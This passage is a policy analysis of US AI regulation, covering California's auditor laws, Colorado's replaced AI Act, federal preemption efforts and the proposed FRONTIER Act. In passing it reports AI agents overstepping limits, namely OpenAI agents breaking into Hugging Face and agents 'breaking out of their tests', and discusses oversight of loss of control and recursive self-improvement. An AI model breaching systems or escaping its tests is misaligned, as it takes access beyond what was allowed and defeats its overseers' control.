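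California addressed who is fit to audit AI companies in two laws that Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 began in February 2025 as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep client records, according to the drafts collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). McNerney replaced the text the following month with a plan for private organisations to certify AI models.

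In that version, a developer sued for personal injury or property damage could have used the certificate as a complete defence. McNerney then weakened the defence to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to disprove. The final law contains neither provision. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A court can therefore count the audit in the developer's favour and still find the developer liable, much as courts already treat compliance with industry custom.

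By 1 January 2028 the Government Operations Agency must decide how to choose "independent verification organizations". Applicants will have to show their qualifications and propose benchmarks and methods. The agency must consider their technical staff, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess. It must also write procedures for suspending or removing verification organizations. These organizations can accept payment at market rates from the companies they assess, as long as the amount does not depend on the findings.

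The law does not require any company to hire one of these organisations. McNerney's office calls the system voluntary in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. According to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), the Assembly passed the milder bill by 67 votes to 6, and no senator opposed the final version.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 covers auditors more broadly. From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts audits of the AI controls a company needs to comply with state law must first register with the same agency. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors cannot review their own work or negotiate for a job with a client during the audit. They also cannot audit a company where they held a relevant job in the previous 12 months. An earlier draft made auditors wait 12 months after an audit before taking a job with the client,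 but the final law does not.

Registered auditors must tell the client about gaps in the evidence or access they received. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the registry after giving notice and a chance to fix the problem. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules instead of many of these requirements. Registration does not mean that the state has tested or endorsed an auditor. The start date slipped from 2027 to 2029 as the bill moved through the legislature.

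Illinois requires audits from 2028 but does not approve auditors. California will approve verifiers, but frontier developers there don't have to use them. An Illinois developer could choose a verifier designated by California, though neither law requires it to.

### Can private auditors keep up?

Supporters of private verification argue that experts can change their tests as soon as models change, while a legislature may need a year or more to amend a statute. Illinois allows for such changes by referring auditors to current "best practices", and California does so by letting verifiers propose their own methods and telling the agency to revise its criteria as the technology develops.

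METR's record partly supports the argument. It revised its tests repeatedly in 2026, while California's legislature failed to fix one definition after the Hugging Face breach. But METR still could not measure the best models reliably, so an organisation that updates its tests often can still fall behind.

Auditors also need standards to audit against. At a debate in Washington on 1 December, Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, said lawmakers first had to define what an AI audit would measure, and suggested using established bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). That would make audits more consistent, but ISO typically takes about three years to develop a standard, longer than California took to go from the first outline of SB 1047 to SB 53.

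The more serious objection is that the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. Fiefia said at the same debate that Utah lawmakers were considering how to prevent this conflict of interest if they made audits mandatory. Illinois's ban on payments tied to results prevents the most blatant abuse, but a company can still replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one the next year, so auditors who want to be rehired have a reason to be lenient.

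Pollution auditing provides good evidence that the problem is real and that governments can reduce it. In 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published a two-year experiment with auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally hired their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution.

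Frontier AI is harder to measure than chimney smoke, so random checks would be less conclusive. But Illinois could adopt the other parts fairly easily. It already charges large developers a share of the cost of running the law, and it could collect audit fees the same way and assign the auditors itself. It would need a list of qualified auditors, which is roughly what California has told its agency to start building.

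Auditors can depend on developers for more than fees. METR used about $400,000 of credits for running AI models in its investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and OpenAI provided them free, according to an article on the *California is deciding who may verify AI* page of Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. The model METR used came from the same family as one that took part in the attack. Illinois forbids a "financial interest" between auditor and developer but does not define the term, so it is unclear whether free credits like these would count.

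The law firm Cooley warns that an audit report could become a "roadmap" for regulators and evidence in lawsuits, and advises developers to consider what legal privilege might protect. This gives companies a reason to want vague reports, even though much of the reason for the public to want detailed ones is that regulators and courts could use them.

Even a weak audit requirement seems better than none, because an auditor with access to internal documents can catch a company that ignores its own framework. California and New York currently depend on investigators or employees to discover this. Annual audits are poorly suited to investigating sudden failures. Arnold and Llerena argue that outside auditors would be well placed to establish the facts after an incident like the Hugging Face breach, but Illinois does not require a special audit after an incident, so months could pass before an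 auditor examined it.

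## Colorado's AI Act, replaced before it took effect

The laws of California, New York and Illinois apply to the few companies that train frontier models. Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, usually called the Colorado AI Act, concerned the far larger number of businesses that use software to help decide who gets a job, a loan or an apartment. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed it on 17 May 2024, and its duties were to begin on 1 February 2026. The legislature postponed that date to 30 June 2026, then replaced the law on 14 May 2026, so no company ever had to comply with it.

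### What the 2024 law required

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) concerned "consequential decisions", meaning those with a material effect on a Colorado resident's access to education, employment, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services, or on their cost or terms. An AI system was "high-risk" if it made such a decision or was a "substantial factor" in making it. The Act had no compute threshold, so even a modest program that ranked job applicants could be high-risk. A frontier model was high-risk only if it was used for such decisions.

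The Act targeted "algorithmic discrimination", the use of an AI system that results in unlawful differential treatment or impact based on age, race, disability, sex or another protected characteristic. A company could cause it without meaning to. For example, a program trained on a firm's past hires might mark down applicants with gaps in their careers, and so reject more women without using an applicant's sex.

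Both developers, which build AI systems, and deployers, which use them, had to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable discrimination. A company that carried out the Act's specific duties could rely on a presumption that it had taken such care, though the attorney general could try to rebut it. The main duties were:

- A developer had to give deployers a summary of the training data, the system's known limitations and the tests for bias. If it learned that its system had probably caused discrimination, it had 90 days to tell the attorney general and its known customers.
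- A deployer had to run a risk management programme and complete an impact assessment every year, and again within 90 days of a substantial modification. The assessment covered the system's purpose, its data, its performance, any risk of discrimination and what the company had done about it.
- A deployer had to tell people before a decision that it was using such a system. After an unfavourable decision, it had to explain the main reasons, let the person correct wrong data and offer an appeal, with human review if technically feasible.

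Deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees could avoid the risk programme and the assessments if they met certain conditions, such as not training the system on their own data. Only the attorney general could enforce the Act, with fines of up to $20,000 per violation, according to The Colorado Sun (2025).

### A signature with reservations

Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic majority leader of the state Senate, introduced the bill on 10 April 2024, and the House passed it on 8 May, according to FastDemocracy's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He had worked with Connecticut senator James Maroney on matching bills that other states could copy. Shortly before the final votes in Colorado, Connecticut's governor said he would veto his state's version. Governor Polis's administration asked Rodriguez to settle for a task force, but Rodriguez continued with the bill.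 The Senate passed it 28 to 7 and the House 41 to 22, with about six Democrats opposed, according to The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Polis to veto the bill, complaining that nobody had first identified the gaps in existing law. The Colorado Technology Association argued that the bill's definition of AI could cover all software. It also expected rejected applicants to appeal every decision they disliked, since they could not know whether discrimination was the cause. Consumer advocates wanted a tougher law. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology told The Colorado Sun (2024) that enforcement was weak and the exemptions for small businesses and trade secrets were too generous, but that the bill was as good as he could have hoped for.

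Polis signed the Act "with reservations". His letter to legislators warned of a "complex compliance regime" and of a patchwork of state rules that would hold back innovation, and he said he hoped the Act would further a national discussion. He asked the sponsors to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, according to The Hill, and told reporters that the 2026 start left "ample time" for changes. Less than a month after the Act became law, he signed a joint letter with Rodriguez and the attorney general, Phil Weiser, promising to revise it to address some of the concerns and accepting that enforcement might have to wait, as IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, reported.

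### Two failed rewrites

Rodriguez introduced the first revision, SB 25-318, on 28 April 2025, with nine days of the session left. At the hearing a week later, the Colorado Technology Association and the Denver chamber of commerce opposed it, banks and other technology groups asked for changes, and the state's main union federation was neutral. No witness supported it, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB25-318* (2025). Rodriguez moved to kill his own bill, and the committee agreed, 5 to 2. The next day, one day before the session ended, House Democrats tried and failed to postpone the Act.

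Polis then called a special session for August, mainly about the budget, and asked legislators to reconsider the Act. By then he was also warning of high costs for state and local governments, according to Akin's *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205* (2025). A Republican bill to repeal the Act failed in committee by 2 votes to 3.

Rodriguez came closer with a compromise on simpler disclosures, a right to correct personal data and a new division of liability between developers and deployers. Late on Sunday 24 August he proposed joint and several liability, under which an injured person can usually collect the full damages from either company. Technology leaders said no other state had such a rule for AI and that developers would leave Colorado, according to The Sum & Substance's *Backers nix regulatory overhaul, delay implementation of Colorado AI law*, and the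 deal had collapsed by Monday morning.

Facing defeat, Rodriguez replaced his revision with a bill that postponed the Act's start to 30 June 2026. Brianna Titone, who had sponsored the 2024 Act in the House, withdrew her name from the new bill and urged colleagues to vote no, saying that big technology companies did not want "any liability". The Senate gave final approval by 29 votes to 3, and Polis signed the bill on 28 August.

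### The lawsuit and the replacement

In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop the Act, arguing that parts of it violated the First Amendment and the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. The Justice Department, which had set up a task force in January to challenge state AI laws, moved to join the case. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) reports that the suit focused on the rules about algorithmic discrimination. An obvious target for the equal protection claim was a provision that did not count it as discrimination if a company used a system solely to widen its pool of applicants in order to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". On 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026).

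Legislators introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, four days later. The Senate passed it on 7 May and the House on 9 May, as FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) shows. Rodriguez was again the lead sponsor, and Titone was a cosponsor. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) compares with the original as follows:

| | 2024 Act | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
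| Decisions covered | Eight areas | The same areas, apart from legal services |
| System's role in the decision | Could change the outcome | Does affect the outcome, and more than trivially |
| Duty of care against discrimination | Yes | No, but existing discrimination law still applies |
| Risk programme and impact assessments | Yes | No |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | No |
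| Notice before a decision | Normally given directly to the person | A prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation of an unfavourable decision | Yes | Yes, within 30 days |
| Correction of wrong data | Yes | Yes, on request |
| Human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general, usually after 60 days to fix the problem |

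The replacement defines human review more strictly. The reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision, must look at the underlying evidence and must not simply default to the system's output.

The new law also settles the dispute that ended the August deal. In lawsuits under Colorado's existing discrimination laws, developers and deployers share fault according to how much each contributed, and the new law does not create joint and several liability. A contract that shifts the cost of one company's own discrimination onto the other is generally void.

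The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers decisions made from that day. The attorney general's rules on explanations, corrections and human review are due by the same date, so companies may have little time to study them. The legislature gave the state's Department of Law $46,190 for this work, assuming it would need two fifths of one full-time employee. xAI's suit was still pending when Polis signed the replacement, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) that the suit could delay the start. EPIC thought the changes might make some or all of xAI's claims moot.

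### What the changes say about the objections

The industry's complaint about definitions was partly fair. Under the 2024 Act, a system's output could be a "substantial factor" merely because it assisted a decision and could alter it, and much office software would meet that test. The replacement narrows the test, but its definition of the technology is, if anything, wider than the old definition of AI. It covers any technology that processes personal data and uses computation to help someone make a decision about an individual. The bill still passed both chambers within nine days with broad bipartisan support, which suggests that opponents of the 2024 Act cared more about the cost of the duties and who would be liable than about which software the law covered.

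EPIC objected that the legislature had removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The strongest argument for this objection is that notices are a poor way to find discrimination. A rejected applicant learns about only one decision, and the data behind it may be accurate. Bias usually shows only when someone compares results for many people, which an impact assessment could have done before the harm spread. People can still sue under older discrimination laws, and the required explanations may give them a place to start, but they will have less evidence than the 2024 Act would have created.

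Polis had signed the law and supported its aim of preventing discrimination, but he wanted national rules. In 2025 he backed a proposal in Congress for a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Weiser, whose office would have enforced the Act, was among the 40 attorneys general who opposed the moratorium.

### Why the Act failed

Technological change explains little of the Act's replacement. Between the signing and the replacement, the longest time horizon of a public model rose from minutes to about 12 hours, but the Act applied according to how a system was used, not how capable it was, and lenders and employers were using automated screening well before ChatGPT. The main objections, to the definitions, the paperwork and the appeals, changed little from 2024 to 2025. Newer AI mainly affected the exemptions. The 2026 law exempts a spreadsheet only if it does not use machine learning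 or large language models, and exempts a general chatbot only if its terms forbid using its content in consequential decisions. Rodriguez explained the replacement by telling CBS News that he had been "a little bit ahead of my time" (*Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026).

The Act's political weakness explains more. The governor never wanted the Act in the form he signed, Connecticut's retreat left Colorado without a partner, and by August 2025 The Colorado Sun (2025) counted Weiser among the critics. Still, legislators rejected the repeal bill and, when the negotiations failed, kept every duty and changed only the effective date. Opponents could block a compromise they disliked, but they did not have the votes to repeal the law without one.

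The delay gave them more chances to get a compromise they liked. As introduced, the bill would have taken effect on 1 July 2025, according to DataGuidance's *Colorado* (2024), less than two months after the first rewrite failed that May. Even the enacted date of 1 February 2026 would have come early in the next regular session, which runs from January to May. The five-month postponement moved the start past the end of that session and gave legislators another full attempt before anyone had to comply. It was also the last regular session for Rodriguez, who had reached his term limit, so he had good reason to settle.

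An earlier effective date might not have saved the Act, though. Polis said he was comfortable with the bill because it would not take effect for some time, so he might have vetoed a version with a shorter delay. Legislators facing a closer deadline might also have agreed to postpone it in May 2025. The long delay probably helped get the law signed, but it also gave critics two years to renegotiate it. The lawsuit came too late to be the original cause of the Act's replacement, since the state's leaders had been trying to rewrite it since June 2024, but the court's order may have made them more willing to drop the duty of care.

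The long delay also meant that nobody found out how much an impact assessment cost, how many people would have appealed or how much discrimination the assessments would have uncovered. Legislators were still relying on predictions in 2026, as they had been in 2024. If the Act had applied for even one year, both sides would have had records to argue from. Illinois could have the same problem, since its legislature meets again before the first audits in 2028.

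## Congress and the fight over overriding state laws

Polis was one of many critics of state AI laws who wanted Congress to write national rules instead. Congress has passed very few AI laws. The Brennan Center for Justice, at New York University's law school, counted more than 150 AI bills in the 2023–2024 Congress, and none became law.

State legislatures pass far more AI laws than Congress. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, or nearly 12%, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The association campaigns against a patchwork of state rules, so it has a reason to prefer a high count. But the National Conference of State Legislatures, which uses its own definition, had already found around 100 enacted measures in 38 states by summer 2025. Many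 of these laws impose few requirements on AI developers because they deal with subjects such as fake images in election campaigns or a state's own use of AI. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois are exceptions.

### Why so few federal bills pass

Existing federal AI statutes are narrow. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020, passed as part of the annual defence bill, coordinates federal research and directed NIST to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, but it puts no duties on AI companies. Its most lasting effect on regulation may be its definition of artificial intelligence, which later bills have reused.

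The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, does bind companies. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. It became law 11 months after Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar introduced it. Few people wanted to defend the conduct it banned, and Congress could pass it without deciding what should happen to state AI laws.

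Fewer than 2% of all bills introduced in Congress in 2023 and 2024 became law. A bill usually needs a committee's approval, and AI falls under several committees. In the Senate, a bill normally needs 60 of 100 votes to end debate. Legislators therefore try to attach their proposals to bills that Congress has to pass, such as the defence bill, where there is little time to debate the proposals.

Committees also compete over AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker of the House in January 2027, had not ruled out a special AI panel, but some incoming committee leaders lobbied against it to protect their own authority, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

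The delay has come despite public support for more AI regulation. In an Annenberg survey cited in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026), 65% of Americans and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Congress can also act quickly on matters related to AI. According to *Passionate debate in the House as bipartisan BAAJA bill takes a step* (Utah Public Radio, 2026), the Senate voted 62 to 33 on 20 November 2026 to pass a permitting bill that would speed up approvals for data centres on federal land, about two months after the bill was introduced.

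Preemption, the power of federal law to override state law, is an obstacle particular to AI regulation. Many companies want a federal AI law mainly because it could override state laws, but many Democrats and some Republicans will not support one that does. A bill about testing AI models can therefore fail because members of Congress disagree about whether it should override state laws.

### Attempts to override state laws without replacing them

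Under the Constitution, a valid federal law prevails over a conflicting state law. Congress can choose how much state law to override. A "ceiling" stops states from imposing stricter rules than the federal ones, while a "floor" overrides only weaker state rules and lets states impose stricter ones. The first serious proposal on AI set a ceiling but included almost no federal rules.

In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state laws that regulated AI models and automated decisions. Republicans had put it in a budget bill, which the Senate can pass with a simple majority. Because such bills must concern the budget, senators rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money. Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, then negotiated a shorter version, but Blackburn withdrew her support and proposed removing the provision. The Senate voted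 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July 2025.

The lopsided vote exaggerates the opposition to preemption, because even Cruz voted to remove the moratorium once the compromise had collapsed. But it showed that nobody could win a majority for blocking state laws while offering little in return. State lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans had all opposed the proposal, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*.

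In November Trump said the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). Republican leaders tried to add preemption of state AI laws to that year's defence bill but gave up in early December.

Trump then signed another executive order, Executive Order 14365, on 11 December 2025. It told the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the federal broadband programme's funds for purposes other than building networks. Alan Butler, director of the privacy group EPIC, replied that the president "does not have the authority" to eliminate state laws (quoted in Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

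Butler was right that the order could not cancel a state law by itself. An order can direct lawyers to sue, but a court would still need to find that the state law breached the Constitution or conflicted with a federal statute. A conflict is difficult to show when Congress has passed no general AI statute. The funding condition had a different weakness, since Congress had created the broadband programme without any such condition.

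On 20 March 2026 the White House published a framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". CCIA's Matt Schruers welcomed its emphasis on American leadership. EPIC called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

The FTC tried another route on 1 July, when it voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. Under the statement, a law like Colorado's AI Act is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. Implied preemption means that a state law gives way even though Congress never expressly said so, usually because a company cannot obey both laws or the state law obstructs the federal one. The argument is weak where the FTC relies on its general ban on unfair and deceptive practices, because states have long enforced consumer protection laws alongside the FTC. A policy statement also only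 sets out an agency's view of the law, and after *Loper Bright*, judges would decide the question for themselves.

These efforts probably had more effect as pressure than as law. Colorado replaced its Act before the FTC voted and before any court had decided whether the original was valid. In Utah a White House letter was enough. But pressure did not work everywhere. In May CCIA asked Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, to veto SB 5, a broad AI law. He signed it, though two years earlier he had threatened to veto Connecticut's counterpart to the Colorado Act.

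### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026, House members Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which offered federal rules in exchange for preempting state laws for three years. It would have required large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would also have written the government's AI testing centre into law. Two Republicans and two Democrats joined them in releasing the draft, including Scott Peters, who had signed the 2024 letter asking Newsom to veto SB 1047.

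In return, the draft would have barred states for three years from specifically regulating the development of AI models, though they could still have regulated how people used and deployed AI. According to a document from Trahan's office, the draft would override state laws including a California law on disclosing training data. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", with state attorneys general helping to enforce the national version. Roll Call noted that the draft did not distinguish between federalising a law and preempting it.

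Brad Carson, who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained that the draft turned the floor of existing state laws into a federal ceiling. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze. Broadband Breakfast reported that they predicted the technology industry would use the freeze in court to attack other state measures. Their fear was reasonable because the line between regulating a model's development and regulating its use is unclear. If a state banned chatbots from encouraging self-harm, it could say it was regulating use, while a company might argue that it could comply only by changing how it trained the model.

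*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) called the draft the best federal frontier safety framework yet proposed, but "net-negative as written" because it would override state laws so broadly.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks revising the parts of the draft about frontier models, then introduced them as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July. Two days earlier, OpenAI had acknowledged that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. In a release from Trahan's office, Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who co-sponsored the bill, cited the incident as the kind that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

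The text, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations. It sorts them by their revenue and their spending on AI development over the previous 36 months, and each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below it:

| Tier | Revenue and AI spending over 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
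| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | Safety framework; yearly outside audit; registration; regular summaries of risks from internal use |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

The spending test partly addresses the complaint that SB 53's revenue test misses small companies with dangerous models. But a company must also pass a revenue test, so a laboratory that spent billions on research and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier. It would still face fines of up to $1 million per violation per day if it failed to report an incident, whereas SB 53 exempts smaller developers from its fines.

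The bill also corrects the main fault in SB 53's definition of an incident by counting theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model even if nobody was hurt. Under this definition, OpenAI would very probably have had to report the Hugging Face breach, though the bill does not define "loss of control" and a company could dispute its meaning.

The proposal's yearly audit of large developers closely follows Illinois's, but the frameworks that auditors check would have to meet federal minimum requirements. No state law sets minimum requirements for these frameworks. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the federal requirements within 180 days and review them every year.

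For the largest companies, a licensed independent verification organization would also judge whether the framework and the company's safeguards were adequate. It would report to the government at least every six months, and within seven days if new information showed that an earlier favourable finding no longer held. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment after an incident; Illinois law does not provide for this. A verifier would lose its licence if technological change made its methods obsolete.

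The standard for adequacy is harder to apply. Safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Nobody can currently estimate with any precision how likely a particular model is to cause a catastrophe, and a company could justify a substantial risk by predicting very large benefits. Verifiers would also be immune from most lawsuits over a catastrophe, which would encourage organisations to take on the work but remove one reason for them to be strict.

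Section 8 goes further than any state law. If a model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", the Secretary of Commerce could suspend its development, release or internal use. A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, with renewals if the Secretary again found the danger existed. The company could demand a hearing and then challenge a final order in federal court. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and individuals who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

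Section 8 would also be the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model on those grounds. This would rule out a directive to a single company, like the one to Anthropic about Mythos, if the directive rested on an imminent catastrophic risk. Companies would get a predictable procedure in exchange for accepting that the government could restrict their models.

### Section 9(b)

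Section 9(b) would bar states from adopting or enforcing any requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, regulate businesses and people who use AI, protect children, and set rules for their own purchases. Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI rests on general laws, so most of it could probably have continued. SB 53's whistleblower rules would probably stay in force because they fall outside the three areas.

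The word "new" could mean either obligations that states create after the bill becomes law or obligations that differ from the federal ones. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the laws the clause targets, but judges interpret the text that Congress passes and may give a summary little weight.

The clause covers more developers than the rest of the bill. The federal duties apply only to models above 10^26 operations, but Section 9 defines a developer as almost anyone who builds or trains an AI model. If a small, specialised biology model turned out to be dangerous, the bill would not regulate its developer, and a state could not require that developer to disclose or audit the risk. The bill would leave the same gap that Newsom raised in his SB 1047 veto, and it would stop California from closing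 it.

The timing is also a problem. The bill sets no later start date for Section 9, so the ban on state rules would begin as soon as the president signed it. The federal mechanism for incident reports could take 180 days, and the duty to publish frameworks would start a year after signing. Assessment by licensed verifiers would start a year after the first suitable verifier got its licence, which could be 18 months after signing or later. If the clause overrides existing laws, the companies would have fewer legal duties in the first months than they have now.

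The June draft's freeze would have expired after three years. In Section 9(b), the sponsors narrowed the subjects that states would lose the power to regulate but set no end date.

### Trahan's rewrite and the November elections

On 19 November 2026 Trahan published a summary of a new version that sets a federal minimum instead of a maximum, so states could keep more protective laws. According to Politico, as summarised by Lau and colleagues, the new version also expands incident reporting. Companies would have to disclose how far they use AI to develop its own successors with few people involved, known as recursive self-improvement, and submit to audits of this process.

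Those requirements address one of the causes of the pacing problem. METR's researchers attributed most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic to AI's own help, based on evidence that outsiders could not fully check. Regular reports on how much of the work AI does would give officials some warning that progress was accelerating. Their usefulness would depend on the definitions, and Trahan has not released the full text. Under a loose definition, a company could say that people still direct its research when they only approve what AI proposes.

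Trahan may proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. She needs him less after the November elections, in which Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), AI and data centres, which the exit poll combined, were a "crucial or major factor" for 56% of voters. Two Democrats and a Republican are to lead a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House, which plans to help write AI bills and investigate AI malfunctions.

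Even so, Democrats cannot pass a law alone. They would need four Republican senators to end debate. If Trump vetoed the bill, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives to override him. Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry, and a floor would not give him the single standard he has demanded. But the signatories of Trump's accord accepted that Congress might later write its terms into law, so a bill limited to auditors and incident reports might have a chance.

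By early December nobody directly involved seemed to expect a quick result. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action on H.R. 9925 after its introduction and referral to two committees on 23 July. The bill expires with the current Congress on 3 January 2027, so Trahan will have to reintroduce her version. At the Washington debate on 1 December, neither Butler nor Utah's Doug Fiefia expected a comprehensive law within a year. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) predicted an "uphill battle" for Democrats, given the incremental pace of legislation. The only AI measures with a realistic chance of passing in the last weeks of the year were limits on chip exports in the defence bill.

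### The case for one national rule

Supporters of a ceiling argue that AI models are national products and that a company cannot sensibly build a separate model for each state. Obernolte said Congress had to ensure that regulation "keeps pace without undermining American innovation", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The federal government also has intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories, which are better placed than a state emergency office to judge whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

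In November 2025, CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Almost all of this, about $561 billion, is extra tax revenue, on the assumption that companies would adopt AI faster and become more productive.

The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on how much state laws slow the adoption of AI. Wagener had very little experience to base this on in November 2025, when SB 53 had not yet taken effect and Colorado's Act had already been postponed. The estimate also covers preemption of state AI laws in general, while the FRONTIER Act would preempt only a few kinds of rule for developers, and most businesses that adopt AI do not build models. Even if Wagener's figure were right, it would be a poor guide to what this bill would save.

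Schruers gave a better example at the December debate. Some states require websites to verify users' ages while also restricting the information companies could keep to do so, Keith reported. These requirements do conflict, and small companies with few lawyers suffer most. But Section 9 would leave the conflict in place because it preserves state laws protecting children.

The industry's general argument fits the FRONTIER Act poorly. The three states' frontier laws are nearly alike and apply to a few rich companies. State rules differ much more on hiring, children, deepfakes and privacy, which the bill leaves to the states. A ceiling would mostly protect frontier developers from future differences among state laws. That protection has some value to them, especially now that Democrats have gained full control of six more state governments.

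### The case for the states

Fiefia argued at the same debate that states had acted because Congress had not, and that their experiments gave Congress examples to build on. Nearly every duty in the FRONTIER Act did appear earlier in a California, New York or Illinois bill. Fiefia also objected to the three-year freeze, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI".

In the three years before the June draft, the longest time horizon of a public model rose from about 4 minutes to about 12 hours, a 180-fold increase. A freeze on state laws in the middle of 2023 would have come before Anthropic, OpenAI or any state had identified most of the problems the draft tried to address. Congress would probably not have foreseen agents breaking out of their tests.

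Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and have states handle children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. The National Governors Association made a similar proposal on 22 November. According to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*, governors of both parties agreed that the federal government should oversee national and international risks, while states should govern how AI is used in areas they already oversee.

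This division is close to the one in Section 9, so the governors and the bill's sponsors may disagree less than they appear to in the fight over preemption. The main question is what happens to state frontier laws before a federal system works, or if it stops working. Fiefia's bill dealt partly with catastrophic risks. He can believe that Congress should handle those risks and still see no reason for Utah to wait.

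Butler suggested that Congress match the strongest state protections. States would then have little reason to add their own, and courts could deal with any direct conflicts. The idea is appealing, but Congress would have to agree on much stronger rules.

### How a ceiling and a floor affect the speed of change

A federal ceiling on state laws makes regulation depend on the federal government's ability to correct its own mistakes. Congress has an unpromising record. The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 overrode a stricter California law on unsolicited email that was about to take effect. Congress has left the main federal rules almost unchanged since, although email and the people who abuse it have changed a great deal.

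The FRONTIER Act reduces this danger by letting the Under Secretary revise the requirements for frameworks and verifiers, which an active official could do faster than most legislatures could amend a statute. But the official could not widen the definition of an incident, and could raise but not lower the thresholds that decide who is covered. The fees the bill authorises would pay only for the register of developers, so the verifier programme would depend on Congress for money.

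A greater danger is that an administration could choose not to use these powers. Federal oversight can weaken quickly without any change in statute, as it did when Biden's order was revoked and the government's testing centre declined. Under a ceiling, states could not step in if that happened again. State attorneys general could sue over breaches of the federal rules but could not replace outdated ones.

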